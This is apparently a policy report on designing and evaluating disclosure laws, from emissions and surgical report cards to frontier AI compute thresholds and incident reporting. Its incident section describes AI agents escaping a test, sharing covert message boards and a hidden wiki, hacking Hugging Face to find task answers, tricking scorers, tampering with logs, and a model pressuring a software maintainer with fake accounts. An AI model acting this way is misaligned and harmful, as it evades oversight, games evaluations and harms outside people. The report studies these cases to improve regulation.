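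Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American sites with Canadian ones because the Canadian sites had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. American sites began measuring in 2010, but the EPA published nothing until January 2012. After publication, American emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones. A site's emissions relative to its peers' in the new data predicted how much it would cut, which suggests that managers were studying their rivals' figures. There was no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public.

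Emissions did not change significantly when the sites first measured them and reported to the EPA in confidence. This finding is less secure than the main one, because Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before 2010. It also differs from the tax evidence, where confidential reports had some effect. The difference may arise because this scheme gave the EPA no power over the emissions themselves.

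In 2013 Britain required its listed companies to state their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their profit margins. The estimate uses verified figures that individual sites had to file under the EU's carbon market both before and after 2013, not the new annual reports. Those figures were already public, so the cut probably happened because companies had to add them up and print the total where directors and investors would see it, much as with mine safety.

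Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which would have pushed emissions in the same direction. Because the carbon market has no data on sites outside Europe, Downar and colleagues can't rule out that companies moved some emissions there, although they cite another study that found no sign of it.

### Fracking and river water

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and brings large amounts of salty wastewater to the surface. From about 2010, American states began requiring companies to disclose the location and operator of each new well and the chemicals used in it.

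Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested the effect on rivers and streams using 325,351 water readings from 2,209 watersheds (areas that drain to a common outlet). The readings did not come from the operators' disclosures. They were taken from 2006 to 2019 and measured four salts common in fracking wastewater.

Suppose the salt level falls from 100 to 85 in watersheds with fracking, and from 100 to 96 in nearby watersheds without it. Rainfall or road salt would have affected both groups, so the estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two declines, 15 minus 4, or 11 points. The states' rules also took effect at different times, so a single national event, such as a drop in the oil price, is less likely to explain the result.

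Salt levels fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect, though the result for one of the four salts was generally not significant. An earlier version, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), gave the top of the range as 17%.

Several checks support the result. Pollutants unrelated to fracking did not fall in the same way. Neither did salts in watersheds with only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover. Salt levels normally spike three to six months after drilling starts, when wastewater comes to the surface, and that spike shrank by 22%. Operators also had fewer spills. They drilled slightly fewer new wells but produced as much from each, so most of the improvement came from handling waste more carefully.

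This is the best evidence here that a disclosure law reduced pollution. The main doubt is that states chose when to act, so the public anger that led to a law might itself have made operators more careful. Bonetti and colleagues tested for this and judged that the timing did not explain their results. They also found larger improvements in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, so the same rule might achieve less without local scrutiny.

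### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

Disclosure can also change conduct for the worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on how heart bypass patients fared with each hospital or surgeon.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 will die, which lowers the death rate from 2.8% to 2%. The surgeon's skill hasn't changed, and the ten patients turned away may go without an operation they needed. Report cards can adjust for patients' risks, but a surgeon who examines a patient will notice dangers that the adjustment leaves out.

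Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied older Americans on Medicare who were at risk of heart surgery. The report cards did some good, because more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases (summarised in NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*). But doctors and hospitals became more selective about which patients they treated. Overall, care used more resources and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards harmed patients and society "at least in the short run", which leaves open whether surgeons later improved.

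An evaluator who looked only at the published death rates could have missed this, because the rates exclude patients who never have an operation. An AI developer could similarly improve its published failure rate by avoiding the hardest tests.

### A checklist for a new reporting law

Before a law takes effect, its drafters should arrange four things:

1. A baseline from before the start. It should cover several years, so that an evaluator can see whether conduct was already improving.
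2. A comparison group outside the law, or a staggered start in which some organisations begin later. Drawing lots for the starting dates is best, because then neither politicians nor companies choose who goes first.
3. An outcome that someone other than the reporting company measures, as with the salt readings in rivers.
4. A watch on what moves out of scope. Massachusetts asks plants why they stopped reporting a chemical. Evaluators should also count the people and activities that the reports leave out, such as patients who never reach surgery.

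The evaluator should publish the plan and the main outcome in advance, for the same reason that a drug company should register a trial.

### What is still possible for frontier AI

SB 53 is already in force in California, so it is too late to plan a baseline there, but researchers can reconstruct part of one. Developers' older system cards and safety frameworks show which tests they described and whether they named an outside evaluator. If newer documents describe more tests or name evaluators more often, that might mean only that the paperwork has improved. Old models are more useful, because an evaluator can run the same safeguard tests on models from before and after the law, if the developers have kept the old ones and allow access. Pollution researchers have no equivalent, since nobody can now measure what came out of a chimney in 1986. Past AI incidents are harder to recover unless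 the companies logged them. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so researchers who want a baseline for those states should save the developers' published documents now.

A comparison group is the hardest thing to get. The three states' laws start at different times, but comparing states is of little help because the laws cover largely the same companies, which usually release the same model across the country. Developers below the revenue threshold have fewer duties, but they also have less money and fewer staff, so they make a poor comparison.

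Choosing at random which companies start first wouldn't help much either. Suppose a legislature had six developers and chose three at random to start reporting a year early. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the law had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three early starters improved more than all the others. That result would be the strongest evidence such an experiment could produce, and one unusual company could prevent it.

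An authority could instead randomize within each company, choosing at random each quarter which risk areas, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, will get an outside check. It would announce the areas but not the individual tests. Six developers, four areas and eight quarters would give 192 observations, although those from the same company would not be fully independent. The authority would learn whether developers test more thoroughly when they expect a check. It would also have to watch for developers moving staff from the unchecked areas to the checked ones, which would exaggerate the benefit.

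Independent measurement is the most practical item on the list. Outside testers can try to break the safeguards of a released model without the developer's help, and victims of cyberattacks can report incidents that a developer missed or left out. To test models that a company uses only internally, outsiders need access. Evaluators will have to judge the law by measures like these, because catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure. A year without one is very weak evidence that the law works, since there would probably have been none without it.

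An authority could see what moves out of scope by requiring each developer to list, with reasons, the tests it has dropped since its last report, the risks it no longer assesses and the work it has handed to other companies. An AI regulator with only a handful of developers to oversee could also call each one about any gaps in its report, which the EPA couldn't do for the more than 20,000 plants that sent it forms.

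## Deciding which developers report and how they count training compute

Overseeing developers this closely is possible only if the law covers few of them. A threshold keeps the number small and spares minor companies the paperwork, but it also gives companies near the threshold a reason to stay below it. They can do less of the activity being measured or change how they measure it. Economists study how often this happens by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold.

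### Companies just below €750 million

The OECD's rule requiring confidential tax reports led to some bunching just below its revenue threshold. Hugger followed 8,542 companies and counted those with revenue between 90% and 100% of the threshold. Before the rule, an average of 235 companies a year were in that range. The number was 6% higher in 2016, 11% higher in 2017 and 21% higher in 2018, when it amounted to about 50 extra companies.

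Ordinary growth may explain part of this, since the number of companies just above the threshold also rose, by about 8%. Hugger therefore also fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the revenue distribution. He found 28% more companies just below the threshold than the curve predicted, with a margin of error from about 8% to 47%.

The excess was about five times as large among private companies as among listed ones, which already publish more about themselves. The excess was 20% among companies with low effective tax rates and 4% among the others. It was also larger among more profitable companies.

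A simple calculation would produce this pattern. Suppose a company expects revenue of €760 million and earns 5% on each extra sale. Turning away €11 million of business would put it below the threshold but cost it €550,000 in profit. That is too much to pay to avoid €100,000 of paperwork, but worthwhile if the report would draw auditors to a tax arrangement worth €1 million a year. Companies far above the threshold would have to give up much more. Half of the companies that dropped into the range from above had been no more than about 11% over the threshold the year before.

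In the published version of the study, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, Hugger suggests doubling his numbers because his database covers only about half of the companies concerned. That would mean roughly 100 companies avoided the rule in 2018, when about 7,000 filed reports, so tax authorities lost little. Frontier AI has so few developers that even one avoiding a reporting rule would matter more.

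Governments can also change a reporting limit themselves. Plants that report to the Toxics Release Inventory could file the short Form A instead of release figures for a chemical if they had no more than 500 pounds of it as waste in a year. In December 2006 the EPA raised this limit to 5,000 pounds for most chemicals, provided the plant released no more than 2,000 pounds. A plant that let 1,900 pounds of solvent evaporate could then stop publishing the figure. The EPA wanted to reduce paperwork, but several states sued, and Congress restored the old limit in March 2009. The change did not affect the main reporting thresholds, so a drafter who wants to protect a disclosure law has to protect the limits for using a short form as well as the thresholds for reporting at all.

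### The thresholds in AI law

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of models above that threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before a proposed rule for quarterly reports had taken effect, and states then adopted the same threshold.

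| Rule | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Who decides whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | The developer, from its own estimate |
| New York's original act (replaced in March 2026) | 10^26, or distillation from a model above that line | Over $100 million in total training costs; at least $5 million for a distilled model | The developer |
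| California, New York and Illinois now | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | The developer |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The developer, but the Commission can add or exempt models |
| Federal order of June 2026 (voluntary) | None | None | The National Security Agency, from classified tests |

In California a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, so the law applies before the final count is known. The revenue threshold takes effect more slowly because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $5 billion in 2027 won't count as a "large" developer, and will have only the lighter duties, until the end of 2027. A startup with billions from investors but no product could also train one of the largest models in the world with only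 the lighter duties.

All three states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it. Without that rule, a technology group could put its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales to stay under the revenue threshold. But the revenue of an investor that owns a large minority share without controlling the developer doesn't count.

### When compute stops tracking capability

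Legislators chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. A compute threshold also excludes most small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

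One problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25×10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but it would be below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

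A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep using more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will be well behind the best models of their time, though they may still be more dangerous than anything available when California passed its law.

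Regulators could instead measure capability directly. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that under the June 2026 federal order, agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This could catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow the scope of its review without telling the public. Developers also can't check a classified threshold themselves before spending money on training.

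The EU sets a compute threshold but can also exempt individual models above it and designate individual models below it, which is better than relying only on a threshold or only on case-by-case decisions. A developer above the threshold can argue for an exemption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission's criteria for designating a model below the threshold include its number of parameters, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles.

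In California, only the legislature can change the numbers, but the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The act also states that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

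### Two ways to estimate training compute

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods. The first starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A token counts each time the model trains on it. One model in the guidelines went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its *D* is about 10 trillion.

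Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *P* must be the number of active parameters. Take a model with 4×10^11 active parameters and 4×10^13 training tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25

This estimate is 4% below the California threshold. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, and this adds 10%. The total is now 1.056×10^26, so the law applies. If the model had 2×10^12 parameters in all and the developer wrongly used that number, the first estimate would have been five times the correct figure.

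The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's theoretical top speed and *U* is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation it performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.46×10^21 in 100 days. The developer would need about 28,000 chips to perform 9.6×10^25 operations in that time. If it recorded 28,000 chips running for 100 days, the two methods agree.

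The estimates won't always agree this closely. The same chips would have performed 8.4×10^25 operations at 35% utilisation but 1.08×10^26 at 45%, which is over the threshold before counting any reinforcement learning.

Under the EU guidelines, a developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%, and the developer should document its method and assumptions. A developer that reports 8×10^24 floating-point operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The three state laws set neither a method nor a margin of error, so a developer near the threshold can choose the lowest reasonable estimate. Legislators could prevent this by applying the law whenever the top of the developer's estimated range is above the threshold.

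*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also calls for standard methods, because compute is hard to estimate for models with complex designs.

### What counts toward the total

The state definitions are short. They include the original training run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The EU guidelines are much more detailed, and their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

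| Use of compute | California, New York and Illinois | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Not mentioned | Doesn't count |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Don't count if only the staff learned from them |
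| Safety tests, and separate models that score the main model's answers | Not mentioned | Don't count |
| Existing weights merged into the model or used as its starting point | An earlier model's training run appears to count when the developer modifies that model | The compute that produced them counts |

These details can determine whether a law applies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts, and the developer then updates it on some of them. Suppose two-thirds of the extra 10% in the example above went into generating attempts. If generating attempts counts, the total is 1.056×10^26. If only the updates count, it is 9.92×10^25, just below the threshold. The state laws include "reinforcement learning" but do not specify whether that covers generating attempts or only the updates.

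Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is a bigger gap. Suppose a company uses a large model with 4×10^11 active parameters to generate 10^13 tokens of private training data. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8×10^24 operations. Training a small model with 2×10^10 parameters on the data takes another 1.2×10^24. The total under the EU guidelines is 9.2×10^24, just below the EU threshold. If the company generated twice as much data and discarded half, the total would be 1.72×10^25, and the small model would be presumed to carry systemic risk.

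In California the same small model would be far below the threshold, even if it had inherited much of the larger model's ability to write malicious code. New York's original act covered a distilled model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature removed the clause in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Removing it was a mistake, because distillation is one of the cheapest ways to build a capable model. To exempt harmless small models, a new clause could apply only to distilled models that perform nearly as well as the original on dangerous tasks.

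It can also be hard to tell whether a company that modifies someone else's model must report. Companies that only use others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

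The uncertainty arises because the compute total includes the original training run, but the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person has used". Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and another downloads it and trains it further with 2×10^25. The model's total of 1.1×10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", so two companies could not avoid the rules by planning this together. But that definition doesn't cover a second company that downloaded the model without coordinating with the first.

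Under an EU rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The second company in the example added only 22%, so it would not become the provider. This threshold exempts thousands of small companies from a provider's duties, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Regulators should therefore be able to designate a modified model based on what it can do, however little compute the modification used.

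### What a compute report should contain

Even if SB 53 made developers state whether a model was above 10^26, a yes or no would not tell an official how close the model was, how the developer had counted or whether the next version would cross the line. A more useful report on the invented model might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Active parameters and tokens, checked against chip records |
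| Main training run | 9.6×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4×10^24 to generate attempts; 3.2×10^24 to update the model |
| Synthetic data and distillation | None |
| Total and range | 1.056×10^26 (between 9.0×10^25 and 1.21×10^26) |
| Hardware for the main run | 28,000 H100 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation |
| Left out of the total | One failed run of 2×10^25 |
| The company's use of all its chips that year | Final training runs 30%, research 45%, other internal use 5%, customers 20% |

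The item on failed runs lets an official ask whether the run really contributed nothing. If the developer restarted from weights saved during that run, the compute used to produce those weights should count.

The last row covers activity that a training total misses. If a developer moves a large share of its chips from serving customers to internal research, it may be relying on an unreleased model to do much of its work. Cal OES would then have a reason to read that developer's summary of internal risks more closely. Developers would have to report their total compute along with the percentages, because a smaller share of a much larger total can still be an increase.

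*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each qualifying model with a national government before release and state its size, its general hardware and the compute used in training, retraining and later improvement. Twice a year, developers would update the entry or confirm it was still correct. The government would keep the registry confidential where necessary and fine companies a percentage of turnover if they failed to comply.

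Confidentiality matters because the inputs reveal more than the total. A rival that knows the number of parameters and tokens learns how the developer balanced model size against the amount of data, which the developer may have needed many expensive experiments to work out. A rival can also estimate costs from chip-hours. The run above used 67 million, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to about $134 million.

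The developer could publish its total training compute as a band, such as 10^26 to 3×10^26, and send the full report to the authority. Rivals can often guess the band, but publishing it would help researchers compare a model's safety results with those of models of similar scale.

### Who could check the figures

A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer rented and for how long, which sets a ceiling on the compute the developer could have used on them. An H100 has a theoretical top speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would take at least 28 million chip-hours or so. A developer that rented only 20 million chip-hours and used 16-bit numbers can't have crossed the threshold on those chips. But chips run faster with less precise numbers, and the EU counts every operation equally, so the provider would also need to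 know the precision the developer used.

A developer with 67 million chip-hours could have performed up to 2.4×10^26 operations, but this doesn't prove that it used them all for training, because many of the chips may have run experiments or served customers. Several large developers also own their data centres or have close business ties with their cloud provider, which makes the provider a less independent source of evidence.

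Electricity records have the same weakness. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 28,000 chips draw about 39 megawatts and use 94 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. An energy company could confirm that a site used this much, but not whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Energy data are most useful for finding a large site that a developer didn't report.

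Outside researchers can estimate compute quite well when a developer publishes a model's weights and describes its training data. For closed models, they have to infer the size from prices, speed and public statements about hardware. Such an estimate could expose a reported figure that is ten times too low, but not one that is 10% too low. Near the threshold, only an inspector with access to the developer's training logs could determine whether the developer had crossed it. Regulators would also need that access for companies that say they are below the threshold, because Illinois requires only developers already above both of its thresholds to hire an auditor.

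### Making the thresholds harder to game

The leading developers are unlikely to train weaker models to avoid a report, since they would lose far more in sales than they would save by not reporting. Their revenue is also too far above $500 million for them to get below it. Avoidance is a greater risk among the companies just behind the leaders, which are more likely to adjust their estimates of training compute than to change their models.

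| Remedy | How it would work for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | Duties increase in several steps, for example at 10^25, 3×10^25 and 10^26 | More thresholds to define, each with a smaller incentive to stay below it |
| Averages over several years | One weak year doesn't take a company out of the rules | Fast-growing companies enter late |
| Group-wide counting | The law adds up revenue and compute across companies under common control | Misses partners and investors without control |
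| Naming companies directly | An authority designates a developer or model below the line | Officials may act arbitrarily or under political pressure |
| A lighter duty below the line | Companies near the threshold file a short declaration | Legislators may later move too many companies onto the short form |

Average revenue is the worst test for AI companies. A startup with revenues of $50 million, $200 million and $1 billion in three successive years would average $417 million, so it would escape the stricter duties just as it became important. It would be better to apply the duties as soon as a company's revenue passes $500 million and keep them in force until it has stayed below that level for three years. A company could then no longer escape the duties by delaying some sales until January.

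The three states already count revenue across a developer's whole group. For compute, the group's count should include training that a contractor or partner does on the developer's behalf. But adding up the compute of a group's unrelated models would make no sense, because training many small models doesn't produce a dangerous one.

Naming companies directly is the only remedy in the table that can cover a capable distilled model well below every compute threshold. The authority should have to publish its criteria and reasons, and the company should be able to appeal. The names of designated companies can be public even if the capability tests have to stay secret.

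The easiest addition would be a yearly declaration from every developer of a model above 10^25 operations. It would state the model's compute band, the estimation method, the top of the estimated range and any distillation from a larger model. Even SB 53's lighter duties for smaller companies apply only to models above 10^26. Most companies that had to file the declaration would already have made the estimate for the EU. Developers must keep records of their method and notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). California would then know which companies were close to the 10^26 threshold and could ask to see the logs of one that reported 9.6×10^25.

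## Designing incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said California's incident reporting rules, which had been in force for six months, did not cover the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide what to report after events like this, as well as when and how.

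### How the breach happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them without the safeguards its commercial products have and blocked their direct access to the internet. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs came two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent, a copy of the model working on its own task, left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they turned the service into a message board. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the board or grasp its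 importance. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI resumed the tests after rebuilding the service, which happened to erase the board.

By 8 July the agents had restored the board and were back on the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its models the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs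 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois have copied the list.

| Kind of incident | The July case |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
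| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The fourth kind also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its wording in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They weren't sure that the agents had deceived anyone, since the agents might have used every available means without hiding it. The exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

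Evidence published in August strengthens the case for reporting. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found that agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. That looks like deceiving the developer. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it showed no material increase in risk. But officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Even if they were wrong, a definition that takes a five-week investigation to apply is poorly suited to giving prompt warning.

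Late amendments to SB 53, listed in the California Assembly analysis, created much of this gap by making some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. The July case would easily have qualified if loss of control counted even when nobody was hurt.

New York's original act had a better definition of an incident, but the legislature replaced it with California's text four months before the breach. The original definition covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a developer's controls. Either event counted if it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

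In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition, as quoted by Constantin, covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is useful because it covers failed attempts. But SB 53's incident reports already cover internal use, so the main obstacle to reporting in July was the harm requirement. OpenAI's wording would also not cover the events of May, when agents had escaped their restrictions but not yet attacked anyone.

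An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suspects that OpenAI's request would also help the company by burdening its competitors. The monitoring duty could have that effect because it is expensive, but filling in a form costs little by comparison.

### What the EU's rules cover

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies to cyberattacks, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the five days began when OpenAI traced the attack to its models on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July.

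Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. One weakness is that the duty begins only when a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. A released model took part in the July attack, but if the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

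Andrš (2026) disagrees in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the act may still apply to models a company never releases. The act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to build its next product might not qualify for this exemption. The Commission could settle the matter by stating explicitly that the act covers a model once it has affected anyone outside the company.

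The other weakness concerns misbehaviour that causes no measurable damage. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had passed messages through a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. The code sets no clear deadline for reporting an event that harms nobody. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and the act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

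### A model that attacked a stranger

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

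This case is further outside what SB 53 covers than the Hugging Face breach is. Nobody was hurt, so it doesn't fit the first three kinds of incident. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but this model deceived a volunteer with no connection to Anthropic.

The table applies four definitions to the three cases.

| Case | The three state laws | EU rules | OpenAI's proposed wording | New York's original act |
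|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Officials in California said no | Yes, at least because a released model took part | Yes | Very likely |
| German wiki | Doubtful | Unclear, though OpenAI filed a report | Probably not | Probably |
| UK test | No | Probably not, since no breach or serious harm followed | Depends on what the malicious code could do | Probably |

### Crash reports without mileage

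Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This trigger works well because the company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame before reporting the crash.

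The reports leave out how far the cars drove. In the first figures, published in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes. Nobody could tell from these counts whose system was safest. Tesla had a very large number of cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained.

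Suppose one company reports 60 crashes over 30 million miles and another reports 20 over 4 million. The first has three times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5. Even rates can mislead if one company drives mostly on motorways and the other in cities.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. If a company redacts all three, readers learn very little about why the car crashed.

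In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the rules. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They must report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the damage exceeds $1,000, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Companies can probably write a better first report in five days than in one, but the drop in reported crashes since then is weak evidence of improved safety, because fewer crashes must be reported.

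### Device failures outside the public database

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. AI laws could define a near miss in the same way.

The FDA puts these reports in a public database. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems instead, and kept the summaries out of that database. In 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported this way since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who looked up the device would have seen less than 1% of the total. The FDA ended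 the programme in 2019 and released the old records.

The summaries made sense, since a regulator doesn't need 10,000 nearly identical descriptions, but leaving them out of the public count was a mistake. The EU's Code lets AI developers group similar incidents, and a grouped report should state how many incidents it covers so that public totals can include them all.

### When more reports are good news

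Suppose an AI developer has 100 incidents in a year and its monitors catch 10% of them, so it reports 10. The next year it has 60 incidents, and better monitors catch half, so it reports 30. Its reports have tripled although its incidents have fallen by 40%. Dividing reports by usage doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for how much people used the models but not for the share of incidents the monitors caught.

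Staging incidents without telling the monitoring team is one way to measure what share of incidents it catches. If the team catches 40 of 50 staged incidents, it probably catches about 80% of similar real ones, so 40 reports of real incidents would suggest that about 50 occurred. The estimate will be too low if models hide their real misbehaviour better than the staged incidents were hidden.

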